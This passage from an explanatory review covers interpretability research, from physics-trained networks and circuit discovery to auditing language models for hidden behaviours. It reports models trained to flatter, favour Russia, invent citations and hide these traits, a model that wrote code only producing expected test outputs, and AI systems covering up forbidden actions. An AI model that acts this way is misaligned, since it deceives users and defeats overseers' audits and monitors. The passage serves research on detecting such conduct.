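where q and k are lists of numbers that the network computes for each atom. The weight determines how much atom j contributes to the update of atom i. The formula doesn't mention distance, so any dependence on distance has to come from training.

On average, attention between two atoms fell with their distance r, roughly as 1/r² in early layers and 1/r in later ones. The electrostatic force between two charges falls as 1/r² and their energy as 1/r. Attention in the early layers also dropped off at around 6 to 12 Å, about where engineers usually set a cutoff for interactions by hand. In later layers, isolated atoms attended to more distant neighbours than tightly packed ones did, which a fixed cutoff wouldn't allow.

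Kreiman and colleagues tested whether the way a network's attention falls with distance depends on the physical law, or only reflects that nearby atoms usually matter more. They kept the shapes of real molecules but replaced their energies with a sum of 1/r^α over all pairs of atoms, where r is the distance between the two atoms and α is 1, 2 or 4. They trained networks on each version and fitted an exponent to the fall in attention with distance. Even with small networks and little data, the fitted exponents rose and fell with the true ones (R² = 0.98), but their values were far from correct. They came closer as the data and the networks grew, though they remained slightly too low. The remaining error may be because few pairs of atoms are very far apart.

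The synthetic test is strong evidence that the attention pattern reflects the law in the data and not just the shapes of the molecules. The evidence for real molecules is weaker because their energy is not a sum of a single power of distance. In the synthetic test, attention also followed the exponent of the energy, which supports the interpretation of the 1/r pattern more directly than that of the 1/r² pattern. Individual attention heads also varied a lot around the averages. Some concentrated on a certain number of nearest atoms, and others attended more to distant atoms than to close ones.

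An attention weight shows how much one atom contributes to another's update, but not what it contributes or whether the contribution affects the predicted energy. To show that the network relies on the pattern, researchers would have to change the attention weights and measure the effect on its predictions.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network applies a law to new tasks. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's law of gravity and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these systems. The network received only positions, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 intervals that it treated like words. It predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999.

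Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Newton's law, which makes the force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/r², explained the ellipses and many other phenomena. To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

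They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits data, to describe its predictions. For one sample of systems, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, and three of them left out distance. The same search found the correct law when they applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method didn't cause the wrong formulas.

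A broader test used 100 small datasets, each labelled with a different simple function of the planets' true state. When trained on one of them, a network with an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics should make similar predictions for systems in similar states. This network often made different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves until at least about 90 per cent of the networks' predicted moves were legal, then fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board. Its board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seemed to have kept only the information its original task required.

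### Why one network found a law and the other did not

The two physics studies differ in both their training tasks and their tests. Kreiman and colleagues trained their network to predict energies and forces, so it needed to learn how these depend on distance, and they examined it on the same task. The orbit network only had to predict positions, and there is more than one way to do that. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

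r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² a, with a = −GM r/|r|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the star, a its acceleration, M the star's mass and G the gravitational constant. If a network sees only the last two positions, it has to work out the acceleration, and therefore the pull of the star. If it sees a long stretch of the orbit, it can fit an ellipse and continue it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested this explanation by changing how much of the orbit a transformer received as input. The transformer fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when it received a long stretch of the orbit, but developed internal representations of the force when it received a short one. All the orbits in their data were around stars of the same mass, which makes the task easier because a network can't infer an unknown mass from two positions.

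They also found a fault in how the original network represented space. Dividing a coordinate into 7,000 "words" hides the fact that neighbouring intervals are close together, so the network has to learn this from the data. A linear probe of its vocabulary recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In small experiments on a simpler oscillation, the error of such a map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

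where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using continuous coordinates, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors didn't build up over a long prediction.

These changes built some background knowledge into the input and the hypothesis set, namely that space is continuous and that the next state depends only on the recent past. They didn't give the network the law of gravity in advance. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but it had much more help because its architecture included Newton's laws of motion.

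Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test was at fault because fine-tuning changes the weights and can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network and trained only a linear probe. The probe's output correlated with the inverse-square law at above 0.90, while fine-tuning reduced the correlation to about 0.05. During fine-tuning, the network stopped using quantities that change along the orbit, such as distance and speed, and relied on constants such as mass. This is consistent with the absence of distance from the strange formulas.

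Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova explosion develops. After full fine-tuning, the networks estimated internal energy well because the fine-tuning had taught them how. Linear probes on the frozen networks did badly, which correctly reflected the original failure.

The high correlation shows that the network contained information about the force, but not that it used this information to predict orbits. The correlation is therefore compatible with the network's failure to apply Newton's law to new tasks. Which result matters more depends on how an engineer plans to adapt the network. An engineer who fine-tunes the whole network can't count on knowledge that fine-tuning erases, but one who trains only a new output layer on a frozen network may be able to use it.

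### Networks with a known algorithm

An algorithm has several steps, so testing for one means finding out which parts of the network carry out which step. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they believe carries out one behaviour. (The arithmetic circuits compiled from Bayesian networks are something different.) The usual tool is activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the network:

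1. **A clean run** on a normal prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".
2. **A corrupted run** on a prompt that lacks the relevant clue, for example because another name replaces the second "John".
3. **A patched run**, in which one component's activity comes from the other run and everything else proceeds normally.

Putting a component's activity from a corrupted run into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer, while putting its clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

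In an ordinary network, nobody knows the correct circuit in advance, so it is hard to tell whether such methods work. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, solves this problem by translating a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, contains networks trained by gradient descent under constraints that make chosen components carry out specified steps. Their weights are closer to those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

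In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used networks of this kind to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. The networks decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for this task. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two count duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it with InterpBench's technique. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so it is hard to tell from their answers which algorithm they use.

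To compare two networks, the method makes variants of each and checks whether a variant's internal activity is closer to that of its original or that of the other network. The score is 1 if the other network is closer half the time and 0 if the original is always closer. Networks with the same program scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score distinguishes broad types of algorithm as well as individual programs.

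On sentences like the one about John and Mary, networks from the same family of language models averaged 0.73 or 0.92, compared with 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. However, the method makes its variants by changing parts outside the circuit, so on ordinary networks it still depends on someone having correctly identified the circuit.

### One network, many explanations

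A network can also contain more than one circuit for the same task. Suppose a network has to say whether exactly one of two statements A and B is true (a function called XOR), with 1 for true and 0 for false. It might have four hidden units,

h₁ = A + B, h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), h₃ = max(0, A − B), h₄ = max(0, B − A),

and answer yes if ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄) is above 0.25. The first two units compute "A or B, but not both". The last two compute "A without B, or B without A". Either pair gives the right answer in all four cases if we delete the other, so the network has two perfect circuits with different algorithms. If we test whether each pair is necessary, the answer is no both times, although deleting both would break the network.

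Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found much more ambiguity in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and searched for explanations in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that agreed with the values it received and produced. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.
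- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could represent their intermediate steps. To count as perfect, a match had to survive interventions, so that changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network always led to the same answer. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of interpretations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five units. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem of multiple interpretations. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

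Many explanations of how a network works can fit its behaviour, even under intervention. If an expert's algorithm passes a test, another algorithm may also pass, so the test is more informative when it includes rival algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world through different quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of changing a network may be good enough for many purposes. It is less satisfactory for testing whether the network follows a particular rule, because rival explanations can differ on that point.

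The ambiguity may be greater in tiny networks than in large ones. XOR has only four input combinations, so few cases could rule an explanation out. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different, but argue that someone would have to show why.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers can't try every circuit in a large network, so they use automatic searches guided by a score called faithfulness. To calculate it, they keep the circuit, replace the activity on all other connections and measure how closely the output matches that of the full network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score. They used four search methods on four language tasks, including the one with John and Mary, and compared circuits of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if it gave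 the right answer more often on new prompts. On three of the tasks, the right answer was whatever the full network answered. The table shows how often the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score.

| Search method | Activity from another prompt | Average activity | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

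With zeros as replacements, the score was not much better than choosing at random, which would be wrong about half the time. With activity from another prompt, the most natural replacement, the score was wrong in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. These mistakes were usually small, and the chosen circuit's answers were right only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often on average.

Some of these reversals may arise because two reasonable measures differ. The main faithfulness score uses the KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities in the output. Suppose the full network gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has the same top answer but a divergence of 0.69. Another that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a different top answer but gets a better score, because its divergence is only 0.007. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the measures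 can differ in this way, but two other faithfulness scores were wrong about as often.

They partly blame the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs that would not occur together in normal use. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts, restored some of the original activity outside the circuits, and recalculated the score. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, although neither circuit had changed. The search for what to restore tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, so the result shows that the replacements can cause the mistakes, but not which activity to restore when the better circuit is unknown.

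The true circuits of the InterpBench networks are known, so they can be compared with the circuits that EAP-IG found. On all ten tasks, EAP-IG's circuits matched the full network's answers at least as well, on average, as the true circuit did. On one task they agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent for the true circuit. Reproducing a network's answers therefore does not prove that a circuit is the network's algorithm. The same limitation applies to the measure Geng and colleagues used to decide which circuit was better.

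### Different circuits, one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a more reassuring interpretation of the many circuits. They studied five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model should continue a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They divided the vocabulary into four groups, from rare to common tokens, and made a set of prompts from each. A fifth set used tokens at their natural frequencies. They ran three searches for each model and set of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

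The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that these differences come from the search, which has to choose among redundant connections and can pick different ones each time, and not from separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of tokens also improved copying in the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Internal activity from one group could also replace that from another.

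The main experiment found no difference, so the researchers checked whether their tests could detect one. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and another that required recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct deletions had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests for circuits detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed very small differences in accuracy, or specialisation inside a single component.

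This partly answers the problem Méloux and colleagues raised. Two circuits that share few connections can carry out the same computation, so a difference in structure doesn't imply a difference in mechanism. But the copying experiment doesn't establish which description of that computation is correct, and in the XOR networks the competing descriptions were different algorithms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that many studies test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend keeping only the selected connections, repeating the search several times to see which connections recur, and testing each circuit under conditions different from those used in the search.

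## Finding implanted behaviour in language models

The tests for symmetries, laws and algorithms all start with a candidate to look for, but an auditor of a finished language model may not have one. Someone could have trained the model to favour a company or a government, and the auditor would have to discover this without seeing the training data.

### An audit with a known answer

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such audits succeed. It uses 56 copies of Llama 3.3, each implanted with one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety.

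The models learned each behaviour in one of two ways. Some trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. This method uses synthetic document finetuning to implant conduct instead of a fact. Others trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. All the models also had further training, in a weaker or stronger version, that made them less likely to admit to the behaviour. The 14 behaviours, two training methods and two strengths of concealment training give 56 models.

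The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours. The run counted as a success if any of them matched the implanted one. This standard is generous because a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten was right. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each tool, so each success rate for a single tool comes from 896 runs.

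| Tool added to chat | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | The model continues plain text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The model continues an answer whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three without automation | The investigator writes each prompt itself | 34.5 to 35.0% |
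| Petri | The investigator reads about 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's internal activity towards that of honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools get text from the model in formats other than an assistant's replies, because that text may contain information missing from the replies. The tools didn't help when the investigator had to write the prompts itself, but they did when a second language model wrote a large, varied set of prompts and returned all the results together.

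User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, worked especially well on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An investigator that never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing odd, and the behaviour was rarely found through chat alone. But the user messages these models wrote included claims to be from Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained model, both of which had the weaker concealment training.

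Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. On document-trained models, automated text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. A likely reason is that text completion can make a document-trained model write more documents like those it was trained on, which may describe the behaviour outright. Demonstrations show a behaviour without describing it, so they give the model no such description to reproduce.

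### Tools for internal activity

Five of the twelve tools used the model's internal activity. Two steered this activity, one towards honesty and the other towards patterns that had accompanied confessions. A third, the logit lens, translates a middle layer's activity directly into the words it would make most likely as the next output.

The fourth tool was a sparse autoencoder. It describes the model's activity h, a long list of numbers, as a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ that can't be negative. In a common version, training minimises

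‖h − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces h, and the second keeps most features switched off. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions reproduce h exactly and add a penalty of 7λ. A strength of 5 on the third also reproduces h exactly but adds only 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then name each feature after the kind of text that switches it on.

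The fifth tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activity as input and answer questions about it. Sheshadri and colleagues collected the model's activity on 50 general prompts and asked the oracle about each token five times.

On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the five tools raised success from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, while the other four tools averaged about 51 per cent. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, success stayed at about 34 per cent with or without the tools. After the stronger concealment training, success was lower with the tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained models.

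Activation oracles and steering towards confessions helped most, and each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, but a sparse autoencoder did help in one case, where a document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. The sparse autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy and find the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. Activation oracles reached 14 of 16. Automated prefilling and text completion each reached 15 of 16, so an auditor could have found the behaviour without looking inside the model.

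### From evidence to a correct answer

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often failed to use its tool. When text completion was not automated, the investigator never tried it in two thirds of runs. It succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the automated version found reliably. It also used prefilling badly, often starting an answer with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

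Misleading output could distract the investigator from questions that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri's test conversations focused on situations such as high-stakes sabotage. After reading summaries of them, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and half of these runs tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri raised successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs with models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong, but successes fell from 60 to 37 with models that hid information to protect animals.

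The investigator did not always form the right hypothesis, even with good evidence. When given impossible programming tasks, one model wrote code that only produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

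The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. The low scores for internal tools therefore partly reflect the investigator's ability, and don't show that the tested model's activity contained no useful evidence.

### Traces of narrow training

If the original model is available, an auditor can look for what finetuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the finetuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in a middle layer,

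δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_finetuned,j − h_original,j),

where j is the position of the token. Averaging removes changes that depend on the particular text and keeps those that occur everywhere. Suppose finetuning raises one number in the layer by 0.1 on every text, and also changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The rise is invisible on a single text. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.01, and the rise stands out clearly.

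Minder and colleagues turned the difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives. They also added a magnified copy to the model's activity while it answered everyday requests. With the difference added, a model trained on false claims about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by starting to write about a scientific cake-baking method. Another model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. They recovered words including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" from it, although no such word appeared in its training data.

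The method was tested on 33 finetuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including 20 models that had learned false facts from documents. An investigator based on GPT-5 received the results and could also question the original and finetuned versions of each model. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying the details. Finding the subject was still easier than finding the exact claim. In the baking example, the investigator recognised technical instruction about cooking but scored only 3 out of 5 for its full description.

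The method depends heavily on narrow training data. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting to an idea that all the finetuning examples share. Removing it from a model's activity made the model worse at predicting its finetuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data mostly removed the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well. Slocum and colleagues mixed their documents with an equal number of web texts for a different reason, so a careful developer might weaken the trace without meaning to.

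AuditBench has the same limitation, because its models also acquired their behaviours through narrow finetuning. A habit that develops gradually during broad training might have no single shared idea behind it. The auditor also needs the original model, which an outsider examining a commercial system may not have.

### Making the output readable

A sparse autoencoder can give an auditor far too much to read. If 50 features are active at each token, a 300-token answer produces 15,000 activations, many related to grammar or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a version that first averages the activity over a whole message, which leaves 50 features in this example. The researchers tried both versions on an answer that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The per-token features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged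 feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

On a larger set of messages, a language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as a complete description 77 per cent of the time. But when it had to pick the right message from ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones, which often contain exact phrases from the text. The averaged features suit an auditor who wants an overview first, but these tests didn't measure whether they lead to more successful audits. Barez and colleagues list other problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

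An auditor who has seen some bad answers can use them to narrow the search. OpenAI collected 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by how much more they contributed to the misaligned answers. Many of the top 100 features were related to misalignment, including features for fraud, hacking and outrage.

Anthropic has also tried to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which consist of two language models. One describes a piece of activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction.

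This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two models could pass information through odd word choices, much as a concept bottleneck can hide it in the decimals of its concept values. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested but its answer didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. On an auditing benchmark, investigators with this tool did better than those without it, even when they had no access to the training data.

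Another option is to train a language model to report behaviours it learned during finetuning. Anthropic introduced a method for this, called introspection adapters, in April 2026.

### What individual neurons do

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron might respond to several unrelated subjects, which suggested that the network had packed them together to save space. Several studies in late 2026 challenged this view.

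An active neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activity, to what the model has computed so far. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to a question about password-cracking software and a question about the author of a Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", which is part of the right answer.

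Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

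Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in safety work. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron before and after finetuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Like the method of Minder and colleagues, this comparison requires the original model, but it doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to check methods for unlearning knowledge of cyberattacks, and found signs that most of the methods tested had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

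In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly.

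These percentages depend on what counts as a single job for a neuron. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. By 2026, Cammarata judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The network was the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the standard too loose.

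Nanda also objects that readable neurons don't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could have a different role in combination with others. This objection matters more for auditing than the exact percentage does. The four hidden units in the XOR example were all easy to describe, yet they supported two different algorithms. An auditor can use readable neurons to find suspicious behaviour, but can't conclude that a model is safe just because each neuron looks harmless.

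### Practical monitors before complete explanations

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

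One reason for Anthropic's change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out why a model acted as it did, and the model's own account may omit the cause.

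According to Lindsey, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity, because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Monitoring is easier than a blind audit in one respect, because developers can decide in advance which kinds of behaviour to watch for.
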